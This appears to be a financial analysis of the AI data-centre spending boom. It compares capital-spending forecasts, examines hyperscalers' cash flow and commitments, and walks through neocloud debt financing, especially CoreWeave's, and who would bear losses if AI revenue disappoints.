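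Fitzgerald makes one exception to the $1 trillion estimate, for "some serious 'pacing' of the AI market", apparently referring to proposals to slow AI development deliberately. The effect on spending would depend on what the companies agreed to limit, since delaying the training of stronger models wouldn't necessarily reduce demand for data centres that run existing ones.

### Forecasts for 2030

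Forecasts of this boom have so far been far too low. In February 2025, Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Capex to Surpass $1 Trillion by 2029* predicted that yearly spending on data centres would pass $1 trillion within five years. RCR Wireless' *DC capex to rise 21% annually through 2029* reported a later Dell'Oro forecast of $1.2 trillion in 2029, with a potential slowdown in 2026. By early 2026, Dell'Oro expected spending to pass $1 trillion that year.

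Dell'Oro Group's forecast of data center capital spending for 2030 was $1.7 trillion in Business Journal Daily's *AI boom will drive data center capital expenditures to $1.7T by 2030*. By August it had risen to more than $3 trillion, according to Dell'Oro's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030*. The research firm Omdia expects only about half as much, according to IEEE ComSoc.

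| Forecaster | What it counts | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell'Oro | All data centre capital spending in 2030 | $1.7 trillion | Over $3 trillion |
| Gartner | Data centre systems in 2030 | $1.36 trillion | $2.16 trillion |
| IDC | AI infrastructure in 2029 | $758 billion | $1.08 trillion ($1.21 trillion for 2030) |
| Omdia | All data centre capital spending in 2030 | – | Nearly $1.6 trillion |

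Some of the differences between the forecasts are only a matter of definition. Gartner's category covers equipment such as servers, for example, while Dell'Oro also counts buildings. But Dell'Oro and Omdia seem to be forecasting much the same thing, so they really do disagree. Omdia expects spending to grow by an average of 17% a year from 2025. If it grew at that rate every year, worldwide spending in 2026 would be about $850 billion, and the budgets of the four big American companies would account for nearly all of it. Omdia's 2030 figure therefore looks too low unless growth is about to slow sharply.

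Dell'Oro expects the four big companies to account for about half of the world's data centre spending through 2030, according to ServerNews' *Капитальные затраты на дата-центры превысят $3 трлн к 2030 году* (2026). The forecasts rise together because any forecaster has to start from these companies' budgets, so their agreement adds little evidence that spending will be that high. If the four halved their plans for 2030, Dell'Oro's total would fall by about a quarter.

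Gartner's forecast rose by 58% in one quarterly update and could presumably fall as quickly. Even a modest error would greatly affect the write-down warning. If spending from 2027 to 2030 came in 25% below the forecast, companies would buy $1.5 trillion less infrastructure, regardless of revenue or how long chips last.

### Cash, debt and share prices

Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow fell 70% to $62 billion in the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

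Amazon's capital spending was $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), so this year's $220 billion is an increase of 72%. Amazon reported that its free cash flow for the past twelve months was minus $42.4 billion, even though its operating cash flow grew 29% from the year before. Another 29% increase would bring operating cash flow to about $217 billion, roughly enough for this year's capital spending but not for the increase planned for 2027.

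Alphabet has to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its 2026 spending forecast, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). If its operations brought in $42 billion in cash, as they did in the third quarter, it would be $21 billion to $31 billion short. But the third quarter was unusually weak, partly because Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up a stock of AI chip systems to sell.

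Alphabet could cover shortfalls like this for quite a while. It held $242.5 billion of cash and securities at the end of June, according to its quarterly report to regulators, *GOOG 10 Q Q2 2026* (2026). It then raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter. Its second-quarter interest bill of $1.3 billion was nearly five times as high as a year earlier, but still only about 3% of operating profit.

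Microsoft is also in a comfortable position. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a "widening financial divide" between the big spenders and says some of Microsoft's rivals are relying more on capital markets.

Lenders have more influence over the industry as a whole. In June, JPMorgan raised its forecast of AI and data centre spending to about $5.5 trillion by 2030, with $4.1 trillion of it coming from debt, according to TechNews' *小摩上調預測，2030 年全球 AI 基建支出估達 5.5 兆美元* (2026). The $5.5 trillion is probably a cumulative total. One extra percentage point of interest on $4.1 trillion would cost borrowers $41 billion a year. JPMorgan's total is $1.5 trillion below the $7 trillion Gartner expects from 2026 to 2030. If JPMorgan's forecast covers about the same years and proves right, Gartner's condition won't be met.

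Shareholders could also force companies to slow their spending. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October results, cutting its market value by $500 billion, on what Chittum calls the worst trading day in the company's history. After a fall like that, Alphabet has to issue about 15% more shares to raise the same amount of money.

However, the fall doesn't clearly show what investors thought of AI spending. Alphabet missed analysts' forecasts for revenue and earnings, and its search revenue rose by 12% when analysts had expected 15%. Amazon, whose shares also fell, had missed forecasts too and given a cautious outlook for the holiday season. Microsoft beat forecasts, and its shares rose.

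Older businesses such as advertising and online shopping still pay for much of the AI buildout, so a slump in either could hold back construction even if AI sold well. In the third quarter, Alphabet's capital spending was $12.2 billion more than the operating profit of the division that includes Search and YouTube, Rijo calculates.

Shortages of power and memory chips could slow construction too, but they don't necessarily reduce spending. Higher memory prices have already led Amazon to raise its budget, and a lack of power mostly delays projects. Spending could therefore match Gartner's spending forecast even if computing capacity grows more slowly than planned.

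### What companies have already promised to buy

At the end of September, Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that hadn't started, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. The purchase commitments had grown by $113 billion in three months, more than twice what Alphabet spent on property and equipment in that time. Alphabet describes three main kinds of obligation in its June report:

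- **Supply agreements.** These reserve suppliers' future production of equipment and components, generally through 2030. Where terms vary, Alphabet counts only the minimum quantity or price it has agreed to.
- **Energy contracts.** These last from two to 26 years and are generally "take-or-pay", which means that Alphabet pays for a minimum amount of energy even if it doesn't use it. They also carry substantial termination fees.
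- **Leases.** These are mostly for data centres, start between 2026 and 2031, and have terms of up to 26 years that Alphabet can't cancel. It would owe the rent on an empty building.

About $201 billion of Alphabet's commitments in June were short-term, roughly as much as its capital spending for all of 2026, so much of its spending for 2027 is probably settled. If all $924 billion of its total commitments went on AI infrastructure by 2030, Alphabet alone would have promised about 15% of Gartner's $6 trillion. The true share is lower, because the total also includes video rights, energy for later decades and parts for systems that Alphabet will sell.

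Some of these commitments may be less binding than they look. The total includes open purchase orders, and Alphabet says the amounts can change with the timing of deliveries. A supplier might also agree to a delay to keep a very large customer. But changing plans can be expensive. SoftBank did so and lost about 30% of the money it had paid towards power equipment.

Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet can take over the lease, sublet the space, or in some cases pay to end the obligation. Defaults are most likely when demand for computing is weak, so Alphabet could end up with extra data centres when it is trying to build fewer.

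Meta is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the sites from 2028 and 2029, Fitzgerald reports. Other investors are paying the rest, so Meta's own budget understates the cost of the projects. Meta would still owe rent on the sites if it cut that budget.

Fear of falling behind makes cuts even harder. Amazon's Andy Jassy told analysts in October, "We can fund this plan." A company that cut back alone would still be hurt by a glut, because its own rents would fall if its rivals built too much.

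### What happens if revenue disappoints

Even so, companies are unlikely to keep increasing spending for years on machines that don't earn back their cost. If AI revenue disappoints in 2027 or 2028, they will probably cut later purchases, and the amount exposed to impairment will shrink. The table shows how much difference this could make. "Halved" means that spending falls to half of the previous year's level and stays there. In every case, 69% of book value is exposed, the share implied by Gartner's $3.5 trillion on the steady path.

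| Spending path | Total spending, 2026–2030 | Book value at the end of 2030 | Exposed to impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady increases | $7.0 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $3.5 trillion |
| Flat after 2027 | $5.8 trillion | $4.0 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| Halved in 2029 | $5.0 trillion | $3.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Halved in 2028 | $4.0 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

The exposed share would probably fall as well, because fewer machines would be competing for the same revenue. If companies halved their spending in 2029, the infrastructure in service in 2030 would have cost about $4.7 trillion. With Alphabet's mix of equipment and buildings, it would have to yield about $0.95 trillion that year to be on course for a 12% return. Gartner's revenue forecast would leave the owners about $0.92 trillion after running costs of 30%. The industry would almost reach the return that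 Gartner doesn't expect until the end of 2032 at the earliest. (If everything lasted only five years, it would still be about 28% short.)

The $3.5 trillion figure assumes that managers keep expanding through several years of poor results, which is a strong reason not to treat it as a prediction. But cutting spending would not help with anything already built, and even the deepest cut in the table leaves $1.8 trillion exposed to write-downs. Companies also have to order equipment and start construction long before they know what customers will pay. If Alphabet decided in mid-2028 that it had overbuilt, it would still have supply agreements running through 2030.

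Cutting spending can also cause write-downs. A half-finished data centre may be worth its book value as long as the owner plans to complete it and fill it with customers. If the owner cancels the project, it loses most of the cash it expected the site to generate, and the site could fail an impairment test it would otherwise have passed.

The cuts would also reduce the income of suppliers, some of which own data centres themselves. Sales of Alphabet's own AI chip systems contributed to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter, and Alphabet expects to book most of the revenue from its existing supply deals in 2027. Amazon reportedly plans to offer its Trainium chips outside AWS by the end of that year. If their customers built fewer data centres, both companies would lose sales. Suppliers with lower profits would also have less money to invest in the AI developers that rent computing from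 data centre owners, so the owners could collect even less rent than they had expected when they made the cuts.

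## Who would bear the losses

Gartner expects the neoclouds to get into trouble first. It predicts that over 80% of them will have failed or been bought by 2030. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) puts their number at more than 200, so over 160 would no longer be independent companies.

The prediction is about how many companies survive, not how many chips or how much debt they hold. Most lenders to the industry might lose little if the roughly 40 survivors included all the big neoclouds, but the losses would be far larger if CoreWeave were among the other 160.

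### Why so few might survive

Gartner blames cost pressure and the lack of a business model that sets neoclouds apart. Customers can rent the same Nvidia chips from a hyperscaler, so a neocloud can't easily charge more for them, and it usually pays more to borrow. CoreWeave pays an average of 7.9% on its debt (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). To repay $100 borrowed for equipment over six years at that rate, it needs about $21.60 a year after running costs. A rival that could borrow at 5% would need $19.70, about 9% less.

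In the second quarter of 2026, AWS earned 39.3 cents of operating profit on each dollar of revenue and Google's cloud business earned 35.5 cents, while CoreWeave lost about 2 cents before interest (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?*). The comparison is a little unfair to CoreWeave, because the AWS and Google figures include storage, databases and other long-established services.

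Gartner also thinks the neoclouds' market will grow too slowly. It expects spending on AI-optimised IaaS to rise from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, or about 38% a year. The book value of CoreWeave's property and equipment grew by 53% in the first six months of 2026.

Gartner puts the market at $42 billion for 2026, but its public forecast doesn't define the market or name the sellers. Gartner divides the total into $19 billion for training models and $23.3 billion for running them, so it should include the computing that AI developers rent. CoreWeave, which competes with the hyperscalers, expects revenue of $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion this year, which would be almost a third of the world market. Anthropic's computing bill would take up most of the rest, so the market is probably a good deal bigger than Gartner's figure.

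Even so, spending is worryingly high relative to the market. CoreWeave plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, nearly as much as Gartner expects all customers to pay for AI-optimised IaaS. If the equipment lasts six years and running costs take 30% of revenue, CoreWeave needs about $13 billion a year in revenue from it to earn a 12% annual return. That is a fifth of the whole market Gartner forecasts for 2027, or a tenth if the market is twice as big.

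### How a neocloud pays for its chips

A typical deal starts with a customer, not with chips. For every $100 of equipment, it might work like this:

1. A customer signs a four-year contract that will bring in $29 a year after running costs.
2. The neocloud sets up a subsidiary to buy the equipment. A lender provides $80 at 8% interest and the neocloud puts in $20. The lender takes the chips and the contract as security, so it can claim them if the payments stop.
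3. The customer's rent goes into the subsidiary's account. The lender gets $24.15 a year, which clears the loan in four years, and the neocloud gets the remaining $4.85.
4. The contract ends, and the neocloud has to find another customer for its old chips.

By then the lender has all its money back with interest, while the neocloud has recovered only $19.40 of its $20. If the neocloud rents out the chips for two more years at $12 a year after running costs, its return is about 22% a year. At $3 a year, the return is 8%. If the chips earn nothing, the neocloud makes a small loss. The risk at renewal therefore falls on its shareholders.

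With a three-year contract, some of that risk would move to the lender, which would still be owed about $22 when the contract ended. If the next customer paid only $12, the neocloud would have to find another $12 elsewhere to make the last loan payment. If it defaulted, the cause would probably be a fall in rents, which would also reduce what the lender could get for the chips.

Lenders try to guard against such losses. Two of CoreWeave's older loans require payments large enough to meet two tests. The cash expected from contracts must be at least 1.4 times the remaining debt payments, and the loan must stay below a set share of the chips' depreciated cost (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*). Under the first test, contract cash could fall by 29% and still cover the debt payments. The second test offers less protection than it seems to, because depreciated cost is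 an accounting figure and buyers may pay much less than that for used chips.

### CoreWeave's debts

CoreWeave is the best-documented neocloud, and its latest results are much better than the spring's but also more precarious. The second-quarter figures come from CoreWeave (2026) and the third-quarter figures from Dina (2026), *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*.

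| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.58 billion | $3.66 billion |
| Operating profit | –$0.05 billion | $0.21 billion |
| Interest | $0.64 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Net loss | $0.63 billion | $0.71 billion |
| Debt at the end of the quarter | $35.1 billion | $46.9 billion |
| Backlog at the end of the quarter | $104 billion | $132.5 billion |

In the second quarter, CoreWeave earned $1.5 billion before depreciation and a few other items, more than twice its interest bill. Its operating profit covered only a quarter of the interest, but that figure understates its ability to pay because depreciation reduces profit without using up cash.

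Repaying the principal is the bigger problem. CoreWeave has to repay $11.0 billion in 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors, up from $6.2 billion three months earlier. It also expects interest of about $1.1 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, which is $4.4 billion a year at that rate. Principal and interest together come to about $15.4 billion, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. CoreWeave therefore can't make its 2027 payments from its current business and needs to grow quickly, borrow again or collect money from customers in advance.

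CoreWeave also depends on very few customers. The two biggest accounted for 30% and 24% of its third-quarter revenue, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026). CoreWeave's revenue was more concentrated a year earlier, when one customer provided 67%. Its competitor Nebius also relies heavily on one customer, which accounted for 33% of Nebius's revenue.

### Do the contracts repay the debt?

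Evan Schlossman, whose investment firm Neostellar holds shares in CoreWeave, argues that the critics are wrong. CoreWeave's contracts are "take-or-pay", so customers must pay whether or not they use the chips, and Schlossman describes the customers as extremely creditworthy (Edwards, 2026, *CoreWeave investor explains how the loss-making AI 'neocloud' provider...*). At the end of June, customers had committed to pay CoreWeave $103.7 billion under these contracts, with 41% due by the end of 2028.

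The totals support Schlossman less than they first appear to, because CoreWeave hasn't bought all the machines it needs to earn its $132.5 billion backlog. At the end of September it had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power and was using about 1.7. If it kept 59% of the backlog before depreciation and interest, as it did with its second-quarter revenue, it would have about $78 billion, far more than its $46.9 billion of debt. But that $78 billion also has to pay for much of the missing equipment and several years of interest.

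Delays matter because a take-or-pay customer has to pay only for computing that the neocloud supplies. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that CoreWeave's filed contracts include this condition. A company might try to limit its obligations by giving notice of force majeure, a claim that events beyond its control may excuse it from a contract. Oracle sent such a notice in September to Blue Owl, the developer of a huge data centre in New Mexico. Edwards reports that Oracle was worried the site wouldn't be ready in 2028.

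CoreWeave's customers also vary in their ability to pay. Microsoft can pay its bills with revenue from Windows and office software, but OpenAI, another major customer, spends about twice what it earns.

Lenders behind the chip loans have a good record so far. In the third quarter, CoreWeave repaid about $1.1 billion on its three oldest chip loans with cash from the contracts behind them. But CoreWeave's total debt grew by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and chip loans accounted for only $8.0 billion of that, after repayments. Most of the rest was notes issued by the parent company and credit from equipment suppliers. Those creditors have no first claim on any contract's cash, so they depend on what the deals have left over and on new funding.

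Schlossman's argument is therefore fairly convincing for a loan secured by a contract with a strong customer. It is much weaker for CoreWeave's bonds, and weaker still for its shares.

### Strain in 2026

Investors seem to consider CoreWeave a risk. In October the yield on its bonds reached 15%, and its shares fell more than 40% that month, according to trend.at's *US-Cloud-Anbieter CoreWeave übertrifft Erwartungen* (2026). In November CoreWeave said it wouldn't issue more unsecured debt at those rates. It was instead arranging a loan of about $4.5 billion at 7% to 7.5%, backed by chips and a contract with Meta.

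*Neoclouds Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while the market for riskier bonds was closed to it. Such a loan gives a company time to find longer-term funding, but if the market is still closed when the loan falls due, the company may have to sell assets or shares at a bad price. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, and predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among neoclouds (Feeley).

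Musk's company competes with the neoclouds, and CoreWeave's Meta loan suggests that lenders had not entirely stopped funding them. Lenders were still willing to lend to a neocloud with no other income if its customer had some. Smaller neoclouds that serve mostly start-ups don't have such customers.

Nvidia has reasons to prevent neoclouds from collapsing. They buy a lot of its chips, and in January it bought $2 billion of shares in one of them, CoreWeave. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* is about how many of these young companies the market, and Nvidia, can support. Nvidia could easily afford to rescue one or two, but doing so would add to the risk it already takes as their supplier.

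### Owners with other income

A hyperscaler could survive losses that would destroy a neocloud. At its current rate, AWS earns enough operating profit to cover a $50 billion write-down in less than nine months. At CoreWeave, a write-down of $5 billion, or 11% of its property and equipment, would have wiped out all its shareholders' equity (the book value of its assets minus everything it owes) at the end of June.

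Hyperscalers' free cash flow has fallen sharply, so they too now rely more on outside money. But they could cut their spending and still earn large profits from their existing businesses.

SpaceX and Oracle fall between the two groups. Musk says SpaceX has raised $40 billion of debt for AI chips and that its credit rating is investment grade, meaning rating agencies consider default unlikely. SpaceX also has income from rocket launches and its Starlink satellite internet service, so its lenders don't depend entirely on income from renting out chips. Oracle has a large software business but has borrowed heavily to build AI infrastructure.

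AI developers own few data centres, so they have little to write down, but they could still lose a great deal. If Anthropic's sales fell short, it would owe rent on computing capacity that it couldn't resell at the price it had agreed to pay. If it failed to pay, the data centres' owners would bear the loss.

### Who is behind the debt

JPMorgan's forecast that companies will borrow $4.1 trillion for AI and data centres by 2030 covers very different kinds of loan. Three companies' borrowing already totals almost $95 billion. CoreWeave's debt grew by $25.9 billion in nine months, Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds in one quarter, and SpaceX has its $40 billion. Alphabet's bondholders, unlike CoreWeave's creditors, can expect repayment from search advertising even if the company's AI data centres do badly, so Alphabet's shareholders would bear nearly all of its losses.

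CoreWeave's June accounts show roughly how a neocloud's failure would divide the losses. Suppose its property and equipment had sold for 70% of book value, or $32.7 billion. With $6.9 billion of cash, that makes $39.6 billion. The lenders behind the chip loans, owed about $13.6 billion, would come first. That would leave $26 billion for claims of about $41 billion from bondholders, suppliers and customers who had paid in advance. They would get about 63 cents on the dollar, and less once landlords had claimed for broken leases. Shareholders would get nothing. (A real bankruptcy would be messier, since each chip loan has its own collateral and some suppliers may have security too.)

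Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, helped neoclouds grow. In early 2023, executives at the investment firm Blackstone debated whether to provide the neocloud CoreWeave with billions of dollars, according to The Information's *How CoreWeave's Debt Binge Brought a Perilous Moment of Reckoning*. Private credit funds often get money from pension schemes and insurers, so their losses can reach pension savers and insurance policyholders.

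CoreWeave now wants to borrow from insurers directly. Its co-founder Brannin McBee told the Financial Times that the insurance industry's access to capital "is unlimited". Insurers tend to prefer investment-grade loans, such as the $8.5 billion loan CoreWeave signed in March, which is reportedly secured on Meta contracts. They would lose money on a loan like that only if Meta stopped paying, perhaps because CoreWeave had failed to deliver, and the chips then sold for too little to cover the debt.

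Feeley thinks lenders will recover most of their money from sites with working power connections, and will value the chips "like inventory". That could hurt anyone who lent against chips in a rented building, because the landlord would keep the powered site, which is the most durable asset.

Losses can also pass from weak companies to strong ones. Alphabet has guaranteed other companies' data centre obligations, and if those companies defaulted, Alphabet's shareholders would bear part of the cost.

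### The wider economy

Write-downs would hurt the economy if they led companies to stop building, lenders to become more cautious, or households to spend less because their shares had fallen. A write-down doesn't reduce economic output by itself, since the money has already been spent and the machines still work.

The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, and that the accompanying boom in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. The effect of construction is small for its scale because companies spend most of the money on imports. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large".

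On those figures, losing the whole direct contribution would hurt the United States economy but wouldn't by itself cause a deep recession. Countries that export chips and memory would also lose some production, which American figures don't count. The fall in share prices could do as much damage as the fall in construction. Furman's estimate measures what the boom has added, but a bust could take away more than that if it led to the kind of credit crisis the BIS fears.

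### What customers might lose or gain

In the part of its note that Hong quotes, Gartner warns customers about supplier mergers, unstable prices, discontinued models and "service rationalization", in which suppliers drop products that don't earn enough. It also mentions "sovereign AI requirements", which are rules about which country's infrastructure or suppliers a company may use. These rules would leave some customers with even fewer alternatives after a wave of mergers.

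Suppose a hospital software company has tested its product on one AI model for a year. If the developer discontinues that model, the company has to retest the product on another, even if the new model is better and cheaper. It could lose more money from the delay than it paid for the AI.

If a neocloud fails, its customers won't necessarily lose service. One of the experts in Kulp (2026), *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, says the assets "don't go away" and would probably get a new owner and new prices. In *CoreWeave* (2026), MacroBusiness likewise expects the company's data centres to keep operating if it goes broke. That makes sense as long as rents cover the running costs, because a creditor who switched the machines off would collect no rent.

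Customers who pay in advance might not get all the computing they paid for if their provider changes owners. At the end of June, CoreWeave had taken $9.7 billion for services it hadn't yet provided, and in November it expected another $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months. These customers are in effect lending CoreWeave money, which it repays in computing. Global Data Center Hub describes this as probably the cheapest capital CoreWeave can raise.

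Other customers could benefit greatly from a glut through lower prices. Suppose a buyer pays $40 for equipment with a book value of $100 and four years of life left. To earn the 12% return Gartner requires, the buyer needs $13.20 a year after running costs, compared with $32.90 for an owner who paid the full $100. If running costs are about $14 a year for both, the buyer can charge 42% less than the owner who paid full price. The previous owner's shareholders and creditors would in effect have paid for the discount.

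How much a customer gained would depend on its contract. A start-up that rents chips by the month could get the lower price immediately, while an AI developer with a five-year take-or-pay contract would keep paying the old one. The low prices might also not last long. Companies would order few new chips while old ones rented for so little, so if demand kept growing, customers could run short of computing again a few years later and have fewer companies to buy it from.
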